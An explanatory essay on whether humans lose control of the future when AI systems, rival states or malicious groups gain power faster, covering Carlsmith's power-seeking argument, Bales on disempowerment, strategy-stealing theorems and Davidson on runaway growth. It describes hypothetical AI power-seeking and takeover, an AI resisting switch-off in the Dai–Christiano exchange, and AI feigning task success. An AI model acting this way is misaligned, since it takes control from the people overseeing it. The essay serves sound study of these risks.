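# Whether humans lose control of the future if other agents' power grows faster than theirs

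## The argument, and what it means by power and control

Humans have long made nearly all of the decisions that shape civilisation, but artificial intelligence (AI) may introduce other decision-makers. According to one argument about the long-term future, if AI systems, foreign states or malicious groups gain power faster than a given group of humans does, those humans will end up with a small share of the total power, and so with little control over what happens. The argument's practical conclusion is that they must increase their own power quickly, before others overtake them.

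An online essay on AI safety, *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing*, contains a plain version of this reasoning. Humanity begins with 100% of the power, then mistakenly hands part of it to an AI system, perhaps by delegating high-level decisions, and the system does not give it back. By itself this loss is limited, just as an investor who loses half of their money to a Ponzi scheme still has the other half. But it could become total if the AI system's power then grows faster than humanity's. For example, if two investors start with $50 each, and one doubles their money every year while the other triples it, the slower investor owns 40% of their joint wealth after one year and about 12% after five. After ten years the slower investor has $51,200, but this is less than 2% of the total.

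Written out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Several parties hold power, and the power of each is growing.
2. The parties whose power grows fastest gain a larger share of the total, and the shares of the slower ones shrink.
3. Power is zero-sum: whatever one party gains, the others lose. (Disputed.)
4. A party's control over the future follows its share of power. (Disputed.)
5. Humans whose power grows too slowly therefore lose control of the future.

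The claim that humans' share of power shrinks is arithmetic, because shares always add up to 100%. The two disputed steps, that control follows share and that power is zero-sum, are claims about the world. The conclusion does not need the zero-sum step. If control follows share, a rival can reduce humans' control by growing faster than they do, without taking anything from anyone. The zero-sum step adds that humans also become weaker in absolute terms, which rules out the reply that everyone could gain at once.

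### Power, share and control

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), defines power as whatever helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of objectives in a given environment. Money, technology, force and allies all count. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* uses the corresponding phrase "flexible influence", meaning influence whose holder can decide later what to use it for. Flexibility matters because power that stays flexible can grow, while power put to a final use is gone. If an AI system held a tenth of the world's power and used all of it to make paperclips (a stock example of a pointless goal), humanity would lose that tenth but no more, because paperclips do not help anyone acquire further power.

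A party's share of power is its fraction of all power. Control over the future means humans' influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. A situation is zero-sum if one party's gain equals the others' combined losses.

Suppose humans hold 90 of the world's 100 units of power, and some decades later they hold 120 of 400. Their power has risen by a third, but their share has fallen from 90% to 30% as other agents have gone from 10 units to 280. This is not zero-sum, because the total has quadrupled. If the total had instead stayed at 100 and humans had fallen to 30 units, their share would also be 30%, but they would have lost two thirds of their power. Humans can cure more diseases and build more houses than before in the growing world, but can do far less in the fixed one. In either world, their ability to defend themselves against the other agents may depend more on the ratio than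 on the amount.

These figures make sense only if power can be measured in a single unit, which is doubtful. Jessica Taylor, in *Pursuing convergent instrumental subgoals on the user's behalf*, imagines that the sun will turn either green or blue in ten years and that nobody knows which. Some people buy solar panels that absorb green light, and others buy panels that absorb blue. Each group will be strong in one future and weak in the other, so no single number expresses how much power it has today. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds the same problem in a formal framework. He sees some truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but warns that it may predict little, because an agent's options cannot always be ranked by how much power they bring. The research group AI Impacts similarly notes that there are many forms of power,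 and that being better at thinking may not beat all of the others in time.

Taylor nevertheless accepts a version of the share step. Unless a catastrophe, such as a severe nuclear winter, stops anyone from settling space, she expects humans' share of the universe's resources to roughly match their share of power when settlement begins. A contributor to *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn't work even for consequentialists* defends something close to the zero-sum step. If people have solved the problem of making AI do what humans want, and what matters is resources in the very long run, then the situation is "mostly unit-sum", meaning that the parties divide a fixed total. The exceptions are events that would destroy the total itself. This view seems reasonable for matter and energy over cosmic timescales, but much less so for the next few decades, when people can still create a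 great deal of power by inventing and building things.

### Three different rivals

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a national-security policy proposal, divides the dangers of advanced AI into rival states, rogue actors and AI systems that escape human control. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, makes a similar division in his essay "The Adolescence of Technology" (covered in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, January 2026). Its headings include "autonomy risks", "misuse for destruction" and "misuse for seizing power" (quoted in Gizmodo's *Anthropic CEO Worries Humanity May Not Be Mature Enough for Advanced AI*). The growth argument puts all of these threats on one scale, although losing to each would mean something different.

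An AI system could take control from all humans at once. Carlsmith makes the best-known case for this in six premises: (1) by 2070 it will become possible to build AI systems that plan, understand how power works, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power; (2) there will be strong incentives to build them; (3) it will be much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than systems that do but still look attractive to deploy; (4) some deployed systems will seek power on a large scale; (5) this will add up to the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity; and (6) that disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Carlsmith put the chance that all six are true at about 5% in 2021 and at more than 10% a year later. None of the premises compares growth rates. The growth argument is best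 seen as one account of how limited power-seeking could become a general loss of control.

If a foreign power became dominant, control would pass from some humans to others. Hendrycks and colleagues attribute the fear of this outcome to the lack of any authority above states. Each state must provide for its own security, so each tries to preserve its relative power. At the extreme they describe a "strategic monopoly", in which one state dominates all the rest. That would be a disaster for the states that lost, but humans would still be making the decisions. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* objects to Amodei's concern about China in particular, arguing that authoritarianism is a fact about how a country treats its own people and does not by itself make the country a threat to others. This is a fair point against inferring danger from a regime's character, but it does not affect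 the reasoning of Hendrycks and colleagues, who derive the rivalry from the absence of a higher authority and would expect it between democracies too.

The link between share of power and control is weakest for a malicious group, which may not want to govern anything and may need only to destroy or coerce. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with limited expertise and a negligible share of the world's power, killed 13 people and injured more than 5,000 with sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI to make far worse attacks possible for similar groups, and they think attackers have the advantage in both biology and cyberattacks on infrastructure. A pathogen multiplies while a cure is being developed, and an intruder needs to find only one flaw that the defenders have missed. If they are right, a group could become more dangerous while its share of power stayed the same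 or even fell, because the danger depends on whether its absolute power is enough for one catastrophic act.

The distinction also matters for the advice to grow quickly, because a measure against one rival may strengthen another. Futurism's *In Excelsis AI* quotes Amodei as saying that taking time to build AI carefully is "in genuine tension" with democracies' need to stay ahead of authoritarian states.

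### When AI gains power, do humans lose it?

Whether humans lose anything when a rival gains power depends on the kind of power it gains. The philosopher Adam Bales examines this question for AI systems in *AI takeover and human disempowerment* (2024). He assumes, for the sake of argument, that they will seek and acquire a great deal of power, and that their goals will include no concern for human flourishing. He then asks whether humans would lose power as a result, a question he thinks other writers have neglected.

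Power-over is the ability to make others do things they would not otherwise do. It does not always disempower them. Bales borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach who decides on training and positions with the team's consent and for its good. Bales calls illegitimate power-over "domination". On one view in political philosophy, the ability to control others is enough for domination, whether or not anyone uses it. Very capable AI systems that ran armies and economies would plausibly dominate humans in that sense. Bales concentrates on the less obvious question of whether they would actively dominate humans.

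Power-to is the capacity to do a broad range of things. Bales is most interested in the capacity to build a good life, which includes getting food and shelter and forming social ties. He calls losing this capacity incapacitation. Disenfranchisement is his term for humanity as a whole losing its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Losing control of the future, as defined above, is disenfranchisement. A human dictator ruling the world would not disenfranchise humanity in this sense, because a human would still be in charge, however little say anyone else had.

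Bales uses these terms to show what is wrong with the simple argument that AI systems will gain power, that one party's gain in power is another's loss, and that humans will therefore lose power. People who predict that AI systems will seek power have power-to in mind, because money and technology help with almost any goal. But one party's gain is another's loss only for domination, which requires a victim, and not for power-to. A researcher who discovers a cure for cancer becomes rich and can do more, and the patients who recover can do more too. The argument therefore uses "power" in two senses and would be valid only if they were the same. Bales speaks of power's "dual nature" where others say "zero-sum", because a strictly zero-sum claim would require a common measure in which gains and losses could cancel out.

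This counts directly against the zero-sum step. Carlsmith's definition describes power-to, which is not zero-sum in general. But Bales sees two ways that AI systems with a great deal of power-to might still disempower humans.

One possibility is that AI systems use their power to gain power over humans. They might want human labour, or they might want to stop humans from shutting them down or building a competitor. Neither aim has to ruin anyone's life. A wealthy AI system could pay wages, and it could remove the threat by keeping people away from a few dangerous technologies, as governments do now. The outcome depends largely on how broad the system's goals are, meaning the time span and scale they cover. A stock-trading system might have the narrow goal of advising on a single trade within the next minute, or the broad goal of making as much money as possible, at any time and by any means.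 The broad goal gives it a reason to extract as much work from people as it can and to treat even slight interference as a threat, which could lead to incapacitation. It also gives it a reason to direct the resources of civilisation as a whole, which could lead to disenfranchisement. A system with narrow goals would have little reason to do any of this, although Bales allows that many such systems might together have the same effect.

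This route also depends on how capable the systems are. Systems that are too weak cannot rule humans, while those that are strong enough would gain little from it, because they do every job better themselves and have nothing to fear from people. A system is both able to rule humans and likely to find it worthwhile only in a middle range, which Bales calls the Goldilocks zone. If AI progresses fairly smoothly, systems will pass through this range at some point. But the range may not exist, because any system capable of ruling humans might already have no need of them. Systems above the range might still change the world in ways that harm people, and they would have one less reason to avoid doing so, since humans would have nothing to offer them.

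Even in the middle range, force might be a bad choice for an AI system. Nations often trade for the benefits of one another's labour, partly because war is expensive and uncertain even for the stronger side. If an AI system attacked humans, they would probably retaliate with the help of whatever AI they still controlled, and in a world with several powerful systems, they might find allies among them. Bales does not conclude that trade is harmless, because economic pressure can also be a form of power over others. But these reasons against using force mean that the argument from AI power to human disempowerment has more steps to defend.

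The other way humans could lose is through the effects of power-to itself. AI systems might steal resources, use up the stocks that are easy to reach, or remake the world in ways that suit people less. None of this involves ruling anyone, so it can happen even if humans are no use and no threat. This risk also depends on how broad a system's goals are. Modest goals take modest resources, but a system whose goals always call for more might leave people without enough to live on. For the extreme case, Bales quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that an AI might have a use for the atoms people are made of. Bales points out that no one has established that AI systems will have goals this broad.

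One of Bales's cases bears on the share step. In it, humans keep most of Earth's resources and live well there, while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation across it. This might happen because the systems care a little about humans, or because humans have weapons that make Earth not worth conquering. People would have at least as much power-to as they have now, and nobody would be dominating them, but they would have no say in most of what civilisation became. So a smaller share of power can mean less control even where power is not zero-sum, provided that control means influence over the whole. Bales leaves it partly open whether this counts as disempowerment, because that depends on how bad the outcome would be.

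Overall, he concludes that radical disempowerment is fairly likely if AI systems turn out to be far more capable than humans and to pursue broad goals without limit, but that the existing arguments for these assumptions are speculative. Dung, in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, is much more confident and concludes that AI will disempower humanity by 2100. One of Dung's premises is that disempowering humanity is useful for a large range of misaligned goals. Whether this holds depends largely on the scope of those goals, because a system whose only goal is to give good advice on the next trade has little reason to disempower anyone.

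### Whose power is an AI's power?

Humans' power includes the power of aligned AI, because power is whatever helps an agent achieve its goals, and an aligned AI pursues what the humans it serves want. An unaligned AI pursues something else. In the example with 400 units, suppose that AI systems hold all of the 280 units that humans do not hold directly. Humans' share is 30% if none of those systems are aligned, 65% if systems with half of the 280 units are aligned, and 100% if all of them are. Whether humans fall behind AI therefore depends partly on alignment. Taylor likewise concludes that if the AI systems that are best at gaining power gain it for humans, humans will keep control of a high percentage of the power in the world.

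This also helps with a dispute about a similar argument, which predicts loss of control from AI's greater competence without mentioning shares. In AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority*, AI systems become much better than humans at making decisions, people hand most decisions over to them, the systems gain control of others through manipulation, and humans lose control of the future. AI Impacts' *Scenario*, a page that rates several such arguments, includes the objection that humans do not generally seem to lose power by owning software far superior to them. A company with better forecasting software than its competitors, for example, usually becomes more powerful. But the objection depends on the software being aligned, since the company benefits because the forecasts serve its purposes. AI Impacts rates the argument as suggestive but not valid as it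 stands, and still sees a substantial risk that AI agents with bad goals will control the future.

In this argument, alignment research is one way to make humans' power grow faster. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* raises the concern that AI may by default be better at convincing people that it did what they wanted than at doing it, which would favour unaligned uses over aligned ones. Whether humans with aligned AI could keep pace depends on the strategy-stealing assumption, the claim that a similarly sized group of humans can match any strategy an unaligned AI uses to gain long-run influence.

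Counting aligned AI on the human side leaves open which humans it serves. An AI that obeyed one small group could help that group seize power from everyone else without reducing humanity's share. AI Impacts notes that the case for fearing competent agents with bad goals seems to apply to corporations too, so people who make that case should explain why corporations are not an existential risk. Carlsmith counts corporations and nations as human, and answers that human abilities still limit them and human values still guide them in important ways. That answer holds only as long as they need people to operate. Some researchers fear gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence because economies, states and cultures stop depending on them, even if no AI system seizes power.

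## Can a majority keep its share of influence?

An AI system whose power grows faster than humans' would be less of a threat if humans could copy how it grows. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* gives the example of a hedge fund that has $1 million and mistakenly lets a competitor have $100,000 of it. The fund's owner splits the remaining $900,000 into nine funds of $100,000 that each invest the way the competitor does. All ten funds should earn about the same on average, so the owner keeps about 90% of the money however fast it grows. Humans could protect their share of power in the same way if a majority can always copy what a minority does.

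### Copying the opponent

Jessica Taylor proves a version of this claim in *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*. In a unit-sum game, players divide a fixed total of 1, and nobody gets less than zero. Each player's share depends on the actions all the players choose, and may also depend on a fact that nobody knows yet, such as the future colour of the sun in Taylor's earlier example. The game is symmetric if the rules treat all players alike, so that two players who swapped actions would also swap shares.

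A coalition is a group of players who choose their actions together. They may choose at random, for instance by rolling a die that only they can see. If every player stands for the same amount of power, a coalition with 99% of the players represents a party with 99% of the power.

Taylor's second theorem concerns a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players, where k is a whole number greater than 1. If the coalition knows how its opponents choose their actions, it can expect to get at least (k − 1)/k of the total, whatever the unknown fact turns out to be.

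The proof is easiest to follow with k = 100, where the coalition has 99% of the players and its opponent has 1%. The coalition divides itself into 99 groups, each as large as the opponent. Each group chooses its actions by the opponent's method but randomizes independently. All 100 groups are now the same size and use the same method, and the rules treat them alike, so each can expect 1/100 of the total. The coalition can therefore expect 99/100. The same reasoning works for any k. If the coalition is larger than it needs to be, the leftover players can do anything. The opponent still expects no more than each of its k − 1 copies, so it cannot expect more than 1/k.

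The guarantee is weaker for smaller majorities, because k has to be a whole number. A coalition with 60% of the players faces an opponent with 40%, so it can form only one group of the opponent's size. The other 20% add nothing to the guarantee, so the coalition is guaranteed only half of the total. A coalition of 70% is guaranteed two thirds, and one of 85% is guaranteed five sixths. In the earlier example, humans and their aligned AI hold 65% of the world's power, but the theorem guarantees them only half.

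A commenter on Taylor's post points out that no better guarantee is possible, because in some games a coalition of nearly two thirds of the players cannot get more than half. For example, five players could each start with a fifth of the total and pick red or blue. Each player who picked the more popular colour then pays a tenth of the total to each player who picked the other one. Two players who work together can hold the other three to half at most by picking different colours. If the three split two against one, the three players with the popular colour end up with nothing, and the two with the other colour end up with half of the total each. One of those two belongs to the coalition of three, so the coalition gets exactly half. If the three all pick the same colour, they end up with 30% between them.

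The copying strategy does not require the majority to keep secrets better than the minority. In Taylor's proof, only the members of a single group need to share their dice rolls, and each group is no larger than the opponent. This matters because she thinks a small coalition could probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse, so a plan that every member of a large coalition had to know might leak.

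### Why a minority has no such guarantee

Taylor's first theorem shows that symmetric rules do not protect a minority. Suppose that 100 players each pick a number from 1 to 1,000, and those who picked the most popular number split a prize equally. A coalition of 51 players chooses a number at random, and all its members agree to pick it. That number is certain to win, and each of the other 49 players has a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking it. Together, those 49 can expect less than 0.1% of the prize, and even less if there are more numbers to choose from.

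Copying the coalition's method of picking a number at random does not help the 49, because they will almost always get a different number and they lack the votes to make it the most popular. The growth argument therefore depends heavily on who has the majority when the competition begins. If humans hold 30% of the power and none of the AI systems are aligned, Taylor's result does not guarantee humans any share of influence.

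Taylor warns that even a majority may find copying hard. In her games, every player can choose from the same actions, but in the real world the best way to gain resources depends on where one is and what one already has. A port can grow rich by charging ships to dock, but an inland town that did the same would earn nothing. Taylor suggests treating an action as a way of turning one's circumstances into a plan for gathering resources. The inland town would then copy the port by charging for whatever its own location offers. She admits that it is not obvious how to infer such an approach from someone else's behaviour, and leaves this as an open problem.

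### From a game to the real future

Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) applies Taylor's result to a world where unaligned AI controls 1% of the resources and humans control the rest. If humans form 99 groups that are each as good at gaining influence as the AI, they should end up with 99% of the influence. This depends on the strategy-stealing assumption, which is that each group can match any strategy the AI uses. The influence the groups gain has to be flexible, because humans do not yet know what they want in the long run.

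"Stealing" is a term from game theory. In the comments on his essay, Christiano explains that an aligned AI would use whatever procedure the unaligned AI used to find its strategy, so nobody has to watch the unaligned AI and imitate its moves. This partly answers two worries in *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing*: that humans might not understand an AI's strategy, and that they might understand it but be unable to carry it out. For example, people understand that the Go program AlphaGo searches through a huge number of possible moves, but nobody can do that in their head. Humans with an equally capable AI of their own would not have to, but this does not help humans who lack one.

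Christiano argues that influence will be roughly proportional to resources. He thinks the long-run outcome depends on which outcomes are possible and on how much weight each group's preferences carry. Present decisions hardly affect what is possible, because that depends mostly on facts about distant stars. Settling space sooner would bring in only slightly more resources, since our choices shift the date by decades and astronomical events take far longer. He also expects that agents with different preferences will eventually stop wasting resources on outcomes they all dislike. The outcome would then depend on the weight of each group's preferences, which comes largely from the resources the group controls. Resource gathering is also the easiest kind of strategy to copy, because an aligned AI can make money exactly as an unaligned one does and put it in a different account.

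The expectation that agents will avoid waste is the weakest of these steps. In the comments, Wei Dai replies that coordination could be hard, especially on a cosmic scale. Christiano also describes strategies that don't involve resources, such as using a parliament's obscure rules to favour one set of values. A group that loses this way may be able to recover only by setting up a different parliament.

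He concludes that the assumption "isn't really true" but is close enough that people can act as if it were and then study how it might fail. Most readers who answered a poll on this conclusion disagreed with it. Of the 23 who gave a probability that it is right, only four went above 50%, and the median was 28%. The poll was small and open to anyone on the forum, so it is better evidence that the assumption is contested than that it is false.

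### Where copying fails

Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail. He does not expect one of them, that our civilisation might be a simulation, to matter much. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, sorts most of the rest into three causes: some goals are easier to pursue than others, the total is not really fixed, or humans want things other than long-term influence.

Christiano considers AI alignment the most important. If every highly capable AI wanted to fill the universe with paperclips, building one would be an excellent strategy, but only for people who wanted paperclips. He sees a milder version of the same problem in institutions. If large organisations work best when they pursue simple measures of success, the values behind those measures gain an advantage. He is less worried about this because most of a company's influence goes to people as wages and dividends, and because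 bureaucracies are bad at defending themselves.

Humans are also fragile. An aligned AI has to keep them alive, if only to find out what they want, so an AI that cares only about paperclips can gain an advantage by threatening to release a plague. Machines are vulnerable too, because they depend on complex infrastructure. If an AI does whatever a person wants, an enemy can also redirect it by persuading that person to want something else. People could protect themselves by talking to others only under strict controls, but Christiano doubts that they would accept this. Some values may also be easier to spread than others, and people with less persuasive values cannot copy that advantage.

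Christiano thinks the most obvious failure in history is that values change from one generation to the next. A 16th-century noble with precise wishes for the future had no good way to make his descendants share them. Christiano is not very troubled by this, partly because today's values would not exist if earlier generations had not given way. The change also has little effect on whether humans keep control, because the descendants who disagree with the noble are human too.

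A minority can also make threats that a majority cannot usefully make. Suppose 99% of agents hold one set of values and 1% hold another, and the 1% threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it. If they carry out the threat, they lose their 1% and the others lose 99%. The majority would gain little from the same threat, because it would be risking 99% of the world for the last 1%. Taylor's proof does not apply here, because it assumes a fixed total, which the threat would destroy. Christiano has no firm view on how serious this is, but can imagine it being "a big deal".

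Agents that do not mind the world being destroyed can also use productive technologies that others avoid as too dangerous. Christiano thinks this matters less, because it seems much easier to cause extinction on purpose than by accident. Dai replies that some people want to kill everyone, for example to end suffering, and could build AI that shares this goal. Christiano agrees that such people would have an advantage. Finnveden adds that a small group has less reason to help pay for protection against extinction, since it benefits from what larger groups spend either way. It can then use the money it saves to gain power.

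Coordination may also favour AI systems, whose goals could be easier to write down and combine. Suppose ten unaligned systems each hold 1% of the world's resources, agree on a joint goal and act as a single party. Humans, who hold the other 90%, can match them only by forming nine groups that are each just as united. Christiano suggests that people could enter a lottery for control of their pooled resources. Each person would expect the same influence as before, and the winner could act as a single party. People could also run joint projects and divide the proceeds, or let members vote against certain uses of them. He thinks such methods are good enough, but admits that many of them work much better among people who trust each other or want similar things. Citizens of rival states might not meet that condition.

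Finally, humans spend most of what they have on things other than the distant future. Suppose that an AI with 1% of the world's resources invests all of it in long-run influence, while humans invest a tenth of their 99%, or 9.9%. The AI then ends up with 1/(1 + 9.9) of the influence, or about 9% (Christiano rounds this to 10%). Its share has risen ninefold, even though the AI is no better at investing than humans are.

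Christiano regards this as a one-time advantage, which the majority might take back by taxing savers. But his calculation covers only a single decision about how much to invest. If humans keep spending most of their returns while the AI reinvests all of its returns, the AI's investments will grow faster and the gap will keep widening. Dai objects that even a one-time loss could deprive people of much of what they care about, if they would wish after careful thought that they had invested more in the future.

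### An AI that defers to human mistakes

Another of Dai's objections applies even if humans know how to build AI that does what they ask. Christiano favours AI that serves its users' short-term preferences, including their preference to remain in control. But users make mistakes, and may not see the value of a strategic location, a good reputation or a technology that takes decades to develop. An AI that goes along with these mistakes will lose influence to one that plans for its own goals as well as it can. Dai compares this to playing chess against a superhuman program. The human can see that the program is taking the better squares, but can do nothing about it except hand every move to another program whose only aim is to win.

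Christiano replies that the user does not need to choose the strategy. By short-term preferences he means something closer to "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want", not instructions like "start a car company". An AI with this instruction can look for useful resources as thoroughly as any rival and let the user decide later how to use them. If the user has reason to think that rivals are gathering more useful resources, the user would want the AI to gather the same ones.

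Dai points out that Christiano's earlier writing described much narrower preferences, such as arranging an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. He suspects that Christiano is relying on narrow preferences to argue that the AI is safe and on broad ones to argue that it can compete. Christiano answers that he means the preferences people would have on reflection, and that the narrow systems are only a step in training the AI that people would use.

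Dai then asks what such an AI would do if its user tried to switch it off. It might resist if it believed that the user would, on reflection, want it to keep running. Christiano responds that it may be wise to make AI always accept human correction, as a safeguard against error. But an AI built this way will sometimes accept a bad correction, which brings back part of the disadvantage that Dai began with.

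Christiano's reply shows that an AI can serve people without waiting for them to work out a strategy. But it means that humans keep their share of influence only if the AI is right about what they want. He accepts this, and says the main way his approach could fail is if the AI is not trying to do the right thing. Rohin Shah, who summarised the essay, similarly expects humans to keep 99% of the resources if they have solved alignment, hold 99% to begin with and do not fight among themselves. He finds it harder to see how they would reach that position, because in the scenarios he usually worries about, people deploy AI without having solved alignment, and the AI gains most of the resources.

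### Stopping a minority instead of copying it

Christiano notes that a large coalition of humans does not have to rely on copying its rivals' strategies, because "a majority can simply stop a minority from doing something bad". For example, if someone threatens to release a plague, the police can arrest them, so nobody else needs to make the same threat. Shah likewise suggests that humans with most of the resources could coordinate to shut down unaligned systems. This would deal with many of the failures on Christiano's list, including those that come from a rival's lack of scruples, but the majority would have to notice the danger and agree on what to do while it is still the stronger side.

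More recent work suggests that humans may need to stop some AI systems to keep others aligned. Taylor's coalitions have fixed members, but AI systems that start out aligned may not stay that way. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, models a population of AI variants in which those that keep more resources for themselves spread faster. The aligned variants give more to humans, so their share of the population shrinks unless something reliably penalises the misaligned ones, such as monitoring, retirement by developers or loss of customers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also warns that aligned AI may not remain aligned if it must compete with powerful misaligned systems. It adds that early success could make governments and companies complacent, as decades without a nuclear war have done.

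Penalties work only on an opponent that cannot escape them. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) describes a superintelligent AI that wants zinc owned by humans and can buy or steal it. The outcome is good for humans as long as a government can punish theft. If the AI is far stronger than any government, it can undo or evade the punishment, and it never trades. The humans' remaining protection is that they can flee, which can give the AI a reason to take only part of the zinc at a time and leave them enough that they stay. Humans in this position have already lost the majority that Christiano's point relies on.

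Mohseni's model quantifies how much harm humans must be able to do to an AI to stay as well off as they were before it. Suppose the AI needs nothing from humans and does not care about them, but its technology makes human resources ten times as productive. Humans would then need only a tenth of the world's resources to be as well off as before. The AI has reason to leave them that much only if a breakdown in relations would make it lose more than a tenth of what it could produce with all the world's resources. Mohseni assumes, without proving it, that humans' ability to do such damage falls behind as AI becomes more capable. This could happen even if humans became no weaker. If they can do the same amount of damage as before while the AI's potential output grows tenfold, the damage falls from, say, 20% of that output to 2%.

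## How differences in growth become differences in power

Taylor's and Christiano's guarantees apply only while humans and their aligned AI hold a majority of the power, so it matters how quickly they could lose that majority. If every party's power grows by the same percentage each year, nobody's share changes. If a party with 99 units of power and a party with 1 unit both grow by 3% a year, each will be about 19 times as powerful after a century, but they will still hold 99% and 1% of the total.

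Unequal growth rates change each group's share of the total slowly at first and then very fast. Suppose humans hold 99 units that grow by 3% a year, while unaligned AI systems hold 1 unit that grows by 30%.

| Year | Humans' power | AI systems' power | Humans' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 1 | 99% |
| 10 | 133 | 14 | 91% |
| 20 | 179 | 190 | 48% |
| 30 | 240 | 2,620 | 8% |

The two sides reach equal power just before year 20, when humans have nearly 80% more power than they started with. Humans could easily miss the danger, because halfway to that point they still hold 91% of the total power.

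How long the AI systems take to catch up depends much more on growth rates than on starting sizes. If they started with half a unit instead of one, they would catch up only three years later. If they started with one unit but grew by 15% a year, catching up would take about 42 years. But no large economy has sustained growth of 30% a year for decades, so the example is relevant only if AI changes how growth works.

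### Growth that speeds up

In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson examines whether the country that leads in AI could become dominant through economic growth alone, without attacking anyone. Today a country can use its output to build more machines, but it cannot build more workers. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which in Davidson's scenario automates physical as well as mental work, would remove this limit. A country could spend its output on AI systems and robots, which would produce more output to spend on still more of them. Growth would then be superexponential, meaning that the growth rate itself would rise over time.

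Davidson models this with the formula

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

where Y0 is a country's starting output, t is the time in years, and k is a constant. Under this formula, a country's growth rate at any moment is k times its current output, so larger economies grow faster. Suppose that k is 0.01 and that two isolated countries start with outputs of 2 and 1. At first they grow by 2% and 1% a year. After 40 years the larger country has an output of 10 and is growing by 10% a year, while the smaller one has an output of 1.7 and is still growing by less than 2%. The leader's share of their joint output has risen from 67% to about 86%. Nine years later the leader's output is 100, the follower's is just under 2, and the leader's share is 98%.

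Both countries grow by the same rule here, and the leader pulls further ahead only because it started larger. The follower's output still nearly doubles over the 49 years. One year after that, the leader's output becomes infinite under the formula, so the formula can describe only the period before physical limits slow growth.

Davidson calls his conclusions speculative and acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth significantly. He estimates that one country could end up with the vast majority of world output only if output eventually doubled every couple of years. He finds it plausible that mature technology could double it in weeks.

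### What it would take to outgrow the world

Countries are not isolated in practice, and a country that trades with others benefits from their growth. The US produces about a quarter of the world's output. If the other countries traded with one another, they would form an economy three times as large and would outgrow the US. Davidson therefore adds the condition that the leader, or the bloc it belongs to, must produce more than half of world output. He thinks the US could reach that share. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the US to about 70%, which is roughly the share it would have if its economy became eight times larger relative to everyone else's. The US and its allies together already produce more than half.

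No country makes everything it needs. If the US stopped trading, it would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about making the machines that produce advanced chips. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might temporarily cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. A leader with more than half of world output would still have more than half of what remained, and if output doubled every year or faster, it would soon make up the loss. The leader could also withdraw from trade gradually, or use the threat of withdrawal to negotiate terms that let it pull ahead. It would have to accept a temporary loss, but Davidson thinks a country might well do that to gain lasting dominance.

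He takes technological diffusion more seriously. A leader has to discover new technology, while those behind can copy it. Economists call this catch-up growth, and it helped Japan and China grow much faster than the US for parts of the 20th century. Davidson sees the same process in AI, where the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques. OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model included a graph of how performance rose with the computing power spent on each answer, and this alone made similar systems much easier to build. Rivals can also train their own AI on the outputs of AI that they pay to use, steal secrets, or take apart the chips and robots they buy.

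A government that tried to block all this would face resistance from its own companies. After AGI, the US would have plenty of mental labour to sell, but most of the world's factories and workers are elsewhere. An American company could make large profits by using its AI to teach German workers to build robots with their existing machines. The robots would then be in Germany, where they could build the next generation. If several American companies competed for this business, German firms might keep most of the gains. To outgrow the rest of the world, the US government would have to forbid such sales, which would make Americans poorer in the short run.

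Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a concerted effort to stop diffusion. He thinks the effort is most likely to come from a bloc of the US and its allies, which could extend existing export controls on AI chips in order to outgrow authoritarian states. A bloc led by China could do the same if China were ahead. A small group that seized power in a coup might try too, because it could have obedient AI run the economy and could refuse any trade that helped outsiders.

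A bloc that outgrew everyone else would also set a dangerous precedent for its own members. If 100 people each control 1% of output, 51 of them could form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, much as 51 players who coordinate in Taylor's number-picking game can take almost the whole prize. But then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresaw this might prefer that no such bloc formed. Davidson doubts that this worry would stop a bloc united by an ideology such as democracy, because no smaller group within it would have an equally strong reason to break away. It would not stop a single country either, because the government could prevent a split.

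Even a successful leader might not stay ahead, because its growth would slow once it reached the limits of technology, and others could then catch up. Expanding into space might prevent this. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, so a country that captured the rest would have far more energy than everyone on Earth combined. If countries claimed resources in space in proportion to their economies, one with 90% of world output would get 90% of the solar system. Davidson points out that this would make the leader's share permanent without raising it, since followers who later matched its technology would have too few resources to catch up. The leader's share would rise only if early arrivals could take more than a proportional share, for example if a country with 60% of world output could claim more than 90% of the solar system. Davidson leaves open whether this is possible.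 Taylor expects humans' share of the universe to match their share of power when settlement begins, which corresponds to the proportional case.

A single company would have a harder task. Davidson estimates that the world's productive physical capital, such as factories and machines, is worth about $400 trillion. Suppose a company with a monopoly on the best AI acquired $1 trillion of this capital and had nine months before its rivals caught up. To pass the world's current total in that time, it would have to double its capital about every month, reaching $512 trillion. Davidson originally thought this unlikely, because he estimated that doubling would take about a year just after AGI. He later added that he finds it more plausible if a burst of progress in AI software comes first. A company would, however, find it easier than a country to stop its technology from spreading, because it decides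 what to sell.

### How long a lead has to last

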